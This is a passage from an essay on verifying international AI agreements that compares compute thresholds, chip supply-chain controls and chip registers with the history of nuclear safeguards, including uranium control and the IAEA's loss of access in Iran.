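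A compute threshold is an attempt to draw this line for AI without restricting too much. It prohibits or regulates training that uses more than a certain amount of computation, whatever the model is for, and leaves smaller training runs and the use of existing models alone. Inspectors then need to determine how much computation a developer has used, which is much easier than determining its purpose. The threshold helps with distinguishability but does little about integration, because inspecting a data center could still expose its other secrets.

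### Four proposed thresholds

Governments have used compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these rules rely on figures from developers, and that no government has an independent technical way to check those figures. Self-reporting may be enough for domestic regulation, but a rival government would want stronger evidence.

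Four 2025 proposals for international agreements go further and would prohibit some training altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set the lowest limit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses humans. The other proposals are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the numbers in these proposals.

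| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP of post-training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

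The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, so the lower limit would stop frontier training now and the higher one would stop it later. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed even Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26. A limit of 10^24 would have ruled out both Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that took about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high would be the worse mistake.

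The limits on computing speed in the last two proposals may matter more than their limits on total computation. A training run held to 10^19 FLOP per second would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the limits refer to 8-bit operations, that rate is equivalent to about 5,000 H100s at full speed.

The lowest proposal would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their peak speed would take about three years to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which training is prohibited. They would reach 10^22, where monitoring would begin, in less than two weeks. So the chip limit makes it slow to break the prohibition in secret, but does much less to enforce the monitoring rule.

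A threshold on training compute has two advantages for a verifier. Developers can calculate the total before they start. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion weights reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Large totals also require many chips running for a long time, which is hard to disguise.

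But computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a virus even though its training computation was far below any of these limits. Developers can also get around a threshold by starting from an existing model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists fine-tuning, reusing parts of other models and enlarging a trained model among the known ways to do this. A rule could add the original model's computation to the total, but inspectors would then have to know where the model came from.

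### Why a threshold has to fall

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / r^t after t years. A compute threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep that capability out of reach.

Estimates of r range from 1.6 to 60. A much-cited 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put it at about 3. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author, gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. He added that his guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 or 60 for the models of 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data. Gundlach estimates 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI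 Progress*.

These figures affect how long an agreement's compute thresholds would remain effective. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training at 10^24 FLOP and would not monitor training below 10^22. If a capability needs 10^24 FLOP today, the compute needed for it would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years at a threefold yearly improvement, two years at tenfold, and about fourteen months at fiftyfold.

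The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure holds the data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress. MIRI measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. The catch-up rate is probably the relevant one for an agreement as long as the worry is a secret copy of an existing model. A secret project to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to distill.

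Some evidence also suggests that thresholds could last longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in a training run of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the best innovations pay off mainly at large scale, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and an agreement that stopped models from growing would also slow efficiency gains. A secret project with few chips would then benefit less from new methods than a large company does. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards and the paper extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude, so I would not want a treaty to depend on this result.

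As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, while increasingly capable models fall below it as training becomes more efficient. Lowering the threshold would require inspectors to monitor smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and, at a threefold yearly improvement, only about 1,000 two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as fewer chips are needed.

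### Post-training and computation in use

Thresholds date from a time when most of the computation went into the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use much more computation for post-training, the later rounds that reward a model for solving problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who used FLOP to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order. This is one reason for a separate limit on post-training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Without it, a developer could keep improving an existing model that was just below the main threshold.

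Computation used to run a model is harder to deal with. A model often does better on a difficult problem if it can reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times as much computation for each task. None of the legal thresholds that Ansari reviews counts this computation.

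Extra reasoning time helps a model only up to a plateau, and getting past it takes research. An older model such as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Long reasoning also needs chips, and Barnett argues that dangerous amounts of it may be possible only in large data centers that an agreement would already monitor. But those data centers would be allowed to run models, so inspectors would have to tell a long and dangerous computation from millions of harmless ones. They would again have to judge the purpose of a computation, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

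One possible fix is to set a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to use long reasoning, and keep a higher one for the rest. The lower threshold would now apply to most leading models, leaving few under the higher one.

The other option is to control use directly. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. If a model is dangerous to run, an agreement has to cover every small cluster that could hold a copy. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring or restricting models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial products, but that none of the twenty was adequate against a capable government running the model itself. An agreement based on training thresholds therefore works best if it starts before anyone has trained a model that is too dangerous to use, and nobody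 knows how to tell in advance when that will happen.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, so that the threshold does not have to fall so fast. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another advance like that could make a threshold obsolete before negotiators could meet. Restricting research makes sense if the aim is to hold capabilities still for decades, but a ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on training. Research into better algorithms can look like ordinary software work, and early experiments may need only a few chips. Inspectors would have no quantity to measure, a difficulty that the Biological Weapons Convention never overcame.

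## Who controls the essential material: uranium and AI chips

A limit on training works only if a state cannot secretly gather enough chips to break it, so someone must control the chips or at least know who holds them. The 1946 planners faced the same problem with uranium and proposed that an international agency own it. Governments later let private companies own nuclear material under licence. AI chips have been privately owned from the start.

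### Three ways to own nuclear material

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Atomic Development Authority keep ownership of nuclear material even while nations leased it for their reactors. This arrangement would be the easiest to verify, because anyone else who claimed to own uranium would be breaking the rules, and the Authority could check its own records to see how much there should be.

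But each mine and plant would still be in some country, whose army could seize it. The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles so that no nation would gain a decisive advantage by turning aggressive. They left open how to compensate countries for their deposits and which mines to work when the world did not need them all.

International ownership also had to begin with a survey of each country's resources. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's version started with a survey of Soviet resources, and that the United States would have disclosed nothing equivalent at that stage. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue.

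Within the United States, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established a state monopoly, giving the government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material. Private prospectors could still mine ore, but companies could not own plutonium or enriched uranium. Any found in private hands was therefore illegal, which made domestic policing simpler.

A state monopoly is less useful to a foreign inspector. The inspector has only one owner to deal with and one set of accounts to check, but a government with a secret bomb program would be writing those accounts. The monopoly protects against theft and smuggling by private parties, but the main risk to an international agreement is cheating by the state itself.

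Congress later let companies run reactors on fuel leased from the government, then ended compulsory government ownership with the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964). According to the legal reference site CustomsMobile, the act ended the government's title to any material it owned only because the law had required it to. From 1973, fuel for power reactors had to be privately owned. Lyall Johnson, who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had held the monopoly, noted in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the act also changed how the commission regulated and distributed the material. An agency that no longer owns the material has to control it by other means, chiefly licences.

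Private companies now usually own uranium under licence. Each company records what it receives, uses and ships, its government compiles these records into national accounts, and in most countries IAEA inspectors check them. Because companies can legally hold enriched uranium, possessing it is not a warning sign, and inspectors have to look for discrepancies in the quantities. But buyers, sellers and shippers all keep their own records, so a government that wants to cheat has to make those records agree.

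Governments control AI chips less tightly than uranium. Some exports need a licence, but in general a company can own as many chips as it can afford. Governments reached the present nuclear arrangement by relaxing a monopoly. To reach a similar arrangement for AI, they would have to impose new controls on an industry that grew up without them.

An agreement could get much of the benefit of international ownership without taking the chips from their owners. The MIRI proposal, for example, would require all but the smallest groups of chips to be kept in monitored sites. Any larger cluster outside those sites would be a violation, like an unauthorized uranium mine, regardless of its purpose or whether a private company owned it. The rule would not address misuse inside the monitored sites.

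### Was uranium scarce enough to control?

The consultants assumed in their plan that rich uranium deposits occurred in only a few places. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that prospectors would find many more sources, but the consultants hoped that a system based on uranium and thorium would remain valid for "the next decade or two".

During the war, the United States and Britain had already set up the Combined Development Trust, an effort led by General Groves to control the world market in uranium ore (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). In a secret letter in December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of output from the countries then producing uranium. Most of that output came from the Belgian Congo.

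Groves's other figures were less reassuring. The group controlled 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, and the rest were in Sweden. It controlled only 35 percent of the deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, regardless of cost, and the rest were in Russia and Argentina. Groves added that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible.

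The corner on uranium slowed the Soviet Union down. According to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021), Soviet scientists had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940, and a large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. In the spring of 1945 the secret police could count only 430 tons of ore. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* lists the uranium shortage among the factors that most delayed the Soviet bomb.

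However, Groves misjudged how the Soviet Union would respond to the shortage. He called its resources "far inferior" and thought it probably could not exploit them unless it completely disregarded the cost. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he thought using low-grade Soviet ore quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". Stalin was willing to disregard the cost, and the secret police forced prisoners to work in the mines.

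The Soviet Union also gained ore by occupying territory. Large deposits lay in Czechoslovakia and in the Soviet zone of Germany, neither of which Groves had mentioned. The German mines produced 17.2 tonnes of uranium in 1946, according to a history by Wismut, the company that ran them. By 1950 or 1951, Wismut had around 200,000 employees. Uranium from these mines went into the first Soviet bomb.

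By July 1948 the CIA had noticed part of the mistake. It told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that its earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. But it still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves's letter.

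The United States also found that it could use poorer ore. The Otago Daily Times' *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (1949) reported that new processes for low-grade Colorado ore would let the country keep making bombs even if war cut off supplies from the Congo and Canada. The government still believed that uranium was scarce, and its buying set off a uranium rush in the Southwest, as Power Magazine recounts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* puts the world's identified recoverable uranium at 7,934,500 tonnes at the start of 2023. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so the identified uranium would be enough for tens of thousands of projects.

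So uranium was scarce enough to delay a determined state, for an unknown length of time, but not to stop it. The 97 percent figure measured who was mining uranium in 1945, and before the bomb hardly anyone had a reason to look for it. A survey and a ban on unauthorized mines might still have worked if there were more deposits, but the Authority would have had a much larger area to monitor. Later controls focused on enrichment and plutonium production, which require plants that are still rare.

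### How an AI chip is made

AI chips are made from silicon, one of the most common elements on earth, but a few companies dominate the difficult steps of turning it into a chip. If control depended on the raw material, AI would be the case the consultants feared, in which the essential material is as common as clay or iron.

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with a lithography machine, which projects patterns of light onto one layer after another. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculations.

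The logic needs very fast memory beside it, or it sits idle much of the time for lack of data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant then joins the logic and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company can do it at comparable scale or with a comparable share of working chips.

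Companies such as Nvidia design and sell AI chips but usually leave the manufacturing to others. Most buyers are companies that own data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

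An agreement could place a control at any of these steps:

| Step | Possible control | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Approve every sale and follow the machines | A new advanced factory, before it makes any chips | Factories that already have machines, or use older ones |
| Logic | Count wafers at the factory | Unreported production | Factories outside the agreement |
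| High-bandwidth memory | Compare memory shipments with finished chips | Secret assembly of AI chips | Memory stockpiled earlier or bought from a new maker |
| Packaging | Record each finished chip | Chips that disappear before delivery | Chips packaged elsewhere |
| Design and sale | Check who is buying | Front companies | Later resale |
| Data centers | License large holdings | Unlicensed clusters | Smuggled chips in hidden sites |

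Inspectors can use memory as a cross-check. An H100 uses five working memory stacks, so if 100,000 stacks went missing, someone might be assembling about 20,000 such chips.

The control on lithography machines most resembles the 1946 rule on mines. It applies early in production, there are few legitimate buyers, and an advanced factory takes years to build. Older machines are the main weakness, because a factory can expose each layer several times to make finer patterns than a single exposure allows. This takes more steps and wastes more chips, but a sufficiently determined government can accept the extra expense, as Stalin did with low-grade uranium ore.

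Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Governments would refuse by default to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They think this would be enough for now, because a secret factory that could make frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. They expect secret factories to become more feasible if breaking an agreement requires less computation.

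Six of the eight proposals compared would track chip production, but only two would restrict exports of the equipment that makes chips. This is a serious omission, because a country could stay outside the agreement, buy the equipment, build its own factory and make chips that the members had no record of.

Controls on production would not cover the millions of chips already sold. For those, governments would need a chip register and would have to find out who owns the 3.36 million chips whose owners are small or unknown. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that developers can avoid controls based on a chip's location by renting computing capacity in another country. An agreement therefore has to cover a data center's users as well as its owner.

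### China's own chips

The companies that dominate the supply chain are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. To China, controls at these companies might look more like the Combined Development Trust than an Atomic Development Authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

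China already makes its own chips, though in much smaller numbers. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million chips to China, under 6 percent of the world total, but that figure counts chips by owner rather than by maker, so it may include foreign-made chips.

The best-known Chinese AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. They are good enough for commercial use, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has run its models on them. Running a model to answer users is easier than training a frontier model, which needs many thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks, so DeepSeek's use of the chips is weaker evidence that they can handle training.

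A country can do a lot of computation with a small share of the world's chips. Suppose China filled one site with 50,000 H100-equivalents that it made itself, about 7 percent of the capacity of the New Carlisle data center. At a third of peak speed, the site would take about six months to do the computation used to train Grok 4, and under nine hours to pass 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits. An agreement that left out China's chip factories would therefore fail, even though China is far behind in total capacity.

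Assuming that the gap will last is also risky. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, like Groves's 97 percent, measures current production. Chips are much harder to make than ore is to mine, so I expect control of chips to last longer than control of uranium did. But the Soviet case is a warning against estimating a rival's progress from what would make commercial sense.

### Chips and fissile material compared

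| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is plentiful, but few countries can enrich uranium or extract plutonium | Few companies can make them, but they make millions |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation that instruments can pick up at close range | Give off no such radiation, though large data centers need a lot of power and cooling |
| Lifespan | Thousands of years or more | Usually several years in commercial service |
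| Civilian demand | Mostly electricity, with some research and medicine | Companies across the economy |
| Ownership | Governments and licensed companies | Mostly private companies that need no licence to own them |
| Can the product be copied? | No, each bomb needs its own material | Yes, model weights are a file |

The short life of chips should help a verifier. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, so a hidden stock stays dangerous for millennia. Hidden chips gradually fail, and they become obsolete as better ones are produced. But if an agreement stopped that production, old chips would become obsolete more slowly, and more efficient training methods would let their owners do more with them.

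Civilian demand makes AI chips harder to control, because companies everywhere rely on them and would lobby hard against any agency that tried to take them over.

Chips may also be more like the equipment in an enrichment plant than like uranium, because a chip can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its fissile material. In this comparison, a model's weights are like the enriched uranium. Stopping the equipment or the chips prevents new production but does not remove the uranium or weights that already exist.

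Unlike enriched uranium, however, weights can be copied. An inspector who measures a stock of enriched uranium can discover a theft because material is missing, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. The thief can then make more copies, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of governing AI through computing power, accept that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

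Control of chips would still limit what people can do with copied weights. A small group of chips may run a model for a few users, but running it for millions, or running many copies at once, takes far more. Controlling chips therefore gives some protection against dangers that grow with the scale of use, but little if a single user with one copy can do great harm, for instance by getting help with a biological weapon.

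### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the comparison because AI is useful across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the research, and that AI changes faster than international institutions can respond. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of the atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

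These objections reinforce each other. Because AI is so useful, controlling it means giving up large benefits, and governments are less willing to do that when they disagree about the danger. Private companies have their own reasons to resist, and by the time everyone agrees, the technology may have changed. On this view, an "IAEA for AI" would copy an agency that has had trouble enforcing its rules, and would apply its methods to something much harder to measure than uranium.

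Zaidi and Dafoe think the nuclear case is worth studying, but they add a difference that may be even more important. Once a country has enough protected weapons to strike back after any attack, further weapons add little to its security. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore accept limits without fearing that they had given up a decisive advantage. AI has no obvious point beyond which further progress adds little. If each new model brings a further military or economic advantage, a country always has something to gain by continuing.

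The main reply is that the analogy only has to hold for chips, the part of AI that governments would control. Sastry and colleagues argue that because chips are physical and come from a few suppliers, governments have leverage over them that they lack over data and algorithms. In a 2023 paper that Hatz also discusses, Mauricio Baker makes a similar argument from the history of nuclear arms control. He thinks that if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance, the problems of verifying AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully.

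Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but it is more a reason to study nuclear history than a reason to support any particular agreement.

The argument that chips can be controlled answers the objection that AI is only software, at least while training a frontier model takes many chips. The argument is much weaker once a dangerous model exists and others have copies. It also doesn't solve the problem of the plateau. A government that expects the next model to decide its rivalry with another country may refuse chip controls precisely because they would work.

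## Declaring and counting the material

An agency that checks dangerous material has to know how much there is and where, whoever owns it. Each inspected state tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and which plants hold it, and inspectors check whether the declaration is true. An agreement on AI chips could work the same way, and chips would be easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors can count them.

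Accounting for nuclear material begins later than the 1946 consultants wanted. The standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons exempts uranium in mines and ore mills, and the full procedure starts once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. From then on, the operator of each plant divides it into accounting areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes inventory at regular intervals. The national authority sends the results to the IAEA.

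Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, and match one plant's shipments with another's receipts. Then they check the records against the material itself. Measuring every container would take too long, so they pick some at random to weigh, test for radiation or sample for laboratory analysis.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has secretly emptied four of them. If inspectors open n of the N cans, any one empty can escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N. When r cans are empty, the chance of finding at least one is about

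1 − (1 − n/N)^r

Opening 88 of the 200 cans gives a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one. The state could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. A sample of 12 would then probably include at least one of those 40, but inspectors would have to measure precisely enough to notice that 200 grams were missing. So they usually make quick checks on many items and precise measurements on a few.

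Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to preserve what it calls continuity of knowledge. A seal carries unique markings and shows whether anyone has opened the container. Some seals contain a loop of optical fiber and record the time of each opening. Inspectors don't have to remeasure a can if its seal is intact. If the seal is broken, they have to recheck the material, although the break doesn't prove that anyone took any.

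### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans this work around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is larger than the smallest amount that could explode. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon.

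| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Either one in an unused compound, such as an oxide | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

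These times assume that the state already has the factories, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

The conversion times in the table help determine how often inspectors visit. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Inspectors can check low-enriched uranium less often because a state would need much longer to use it in a weapon. But a month is still longer than the conversion time for highly enriched uranium, so a well-prepared state might finish its weapon parts before the next scheduled check.

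### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator works out whether anything is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For sealed items such as fuel rods, the difference between the declared and counted amounts should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder almost never get zero, because some of it sticks to pipes, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error.

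A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, separate 8,000 kg, ship 7,900 kg and find 590 kg in stock at the end. That is 10 kg less than its records imply, and the difference is more than a significant quantity. But the IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent at such plants, a standard based on operating experience up to the 1970s. One percent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors can conclude almost nothing from a 10 kg shortfall.

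The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so the discrepancy will sometimes be larger even at a plant where nothing has been diverted. If inspectors want no more than a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, they can't raise one until their measurements show about 186 kg missing. A state that diverted 8 kg would increase the chance of an alarm from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent, and it wouldn't need to falsify its records, because the loss would look like ordinary measurement error. The chance of an alarm would reach 95 percent only if the state took nearly 320 kg, or about forty significant quantities.

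One remedy is to account for the plutonium more often. The plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and a 1 percent error on that is only 1.5 kg, so the sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. In practice the error would be larger, because the operator also has to estimate how much plutonium is inside the equipment while it is running. Weekly accounting is also much less effective against slow theft, since 150 grams a week adds up to nearly 8 kg in a year. Nor does it correct a scale that always reads slightly high, because the same error recurs every week.

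Inspectors therefore also monitor the exits. Plutonium has to leave through a door or a pipe, where radiation detectors can register it. Inspectors check the building against its design, partly to look for undeclared exits, and they may be present all the time at plants with a lot of plutonium. They can then tell whether any material left by an unauthorized route much more precisely than they can tell whether the annual total balances.

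Bookkeeping is therefore weakest at large reprocessing plants. The 1946 plan would have kept these plants out of national control. Later safeguards instead use equipment and inspectors to make up for the weak accounts, which works only as long as the state lets both stay.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how inspectors can lose access. Before June 2025, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA stopped its inspections when Israel began attacking nuclear sites on 13 June. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

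On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has not reported where the material that was at the bombed sites is now.

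The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. Those 440.9 kg contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent stock, and estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. The accounts were therefore in good condition when the inspections stopped.

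By 30 July the one-month goal had passed, and the IAEA told Iran that verification was overdue. In its next report under the same title, in November, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed sites. By then inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant and to several undamaged facilities in Tehran. In September Iran had agreed on procedures for further inspections, but it terminated that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding that Iran report more on its nuclear program.

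Satellites could fill only a small part of the gap. In early 2026, images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Iran refused the IAEA's request to inspect the tunnels. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February and stopped inspections again. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

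Grossi said that month that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That may be right, but inspectors haven't verified it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

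By November 2026 little had changed. Inspectors had recently visited Bushehr but not the bombed sites, and Grossi reported that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. He suggested that Iran readmit inspectors in stages (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes, an extreme version of the fear of inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe.

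To restore the accounts, Iran would have to readmit the inspectors and report what uranium it has, and the inspectors would have to measure it all again. If the total fell 30 kg short, they couldn't tell from the old records whether the missing uranium was under rubble or in a secret store. The accounting method had tracked nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent until the attacks, but even good accounts go out of date quickly when nobody can update them.

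The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, much earlier. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them, so the agency can't say how many Iran has. Centrifuges, like chips, are discrete and easy to count, but that didn't help once new ones could leave the workshops without an inspector seeing them.

### A register of chips

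A chip register would apply the same accounting to AI hardware. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Each chip would get an entry listing its serial number, type and owner when it left the factory. Whenever it moved, the sender and the receiver would both report the transfer, and a transfer reported by only one of them would show that a chip had gone missing on the way. The last entry would record which data center the chip was installed in.

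The balance for a data center is calculated the same way as for a plutonium plant, but it should always come to zero. If a site had 100,000 chips in January, received 20,000, shipped out 5,000 and has 114,990 in December, ten are missing. Measurement error can't explain the difference, though a clerical mistake might.

The obvious way to hide a theft of chips is to report them as broken. If 5 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, the operator would write off 5,000, and some of those might still be working elsewhere. The IAEA has a similar problem with plutonium that operators declare as waste, since a state can use unverified discards to make its accounts balance. A fairly cheap remedy for chips would be for operators to keep every dead one until an inspector had checked it and watched its destruction.

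*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential hardware report modeled on the itemized lists that nuclear plants submit. It would cover a data center's processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling as well as its AI chips. The extra detail would help inspectors notice inconsistencies, such as cooling for twice as many chips as the operator has declared. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low at present because no international body has the power to demand it. That obstacle is political, since data center operators presumably already keep most of this information.

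Inspectors could start counting chips in person almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification. They would visit data centers, examine the chips for tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. They would need to check the chips directly, because a server case with the right serial number might be empty.

The alternative is to have chips report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip must be less than 600 km away. The inspected state can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't make the chip seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

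This method shows roughly which region a chip is in, but it wouldn't detect a move across the street. Governments might prefer this imprecision because it reveals less than an inspector would see. The method's main weakness is the chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for example by leaving a small computer in the old data center to answer for a chip that has been moved. Present chips can't protect their keys against a well-funded government. Until they can, remote checks are more useful against smugglers than against states, and an agreement between rivals would need people to count the chips.

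### The opening inventory

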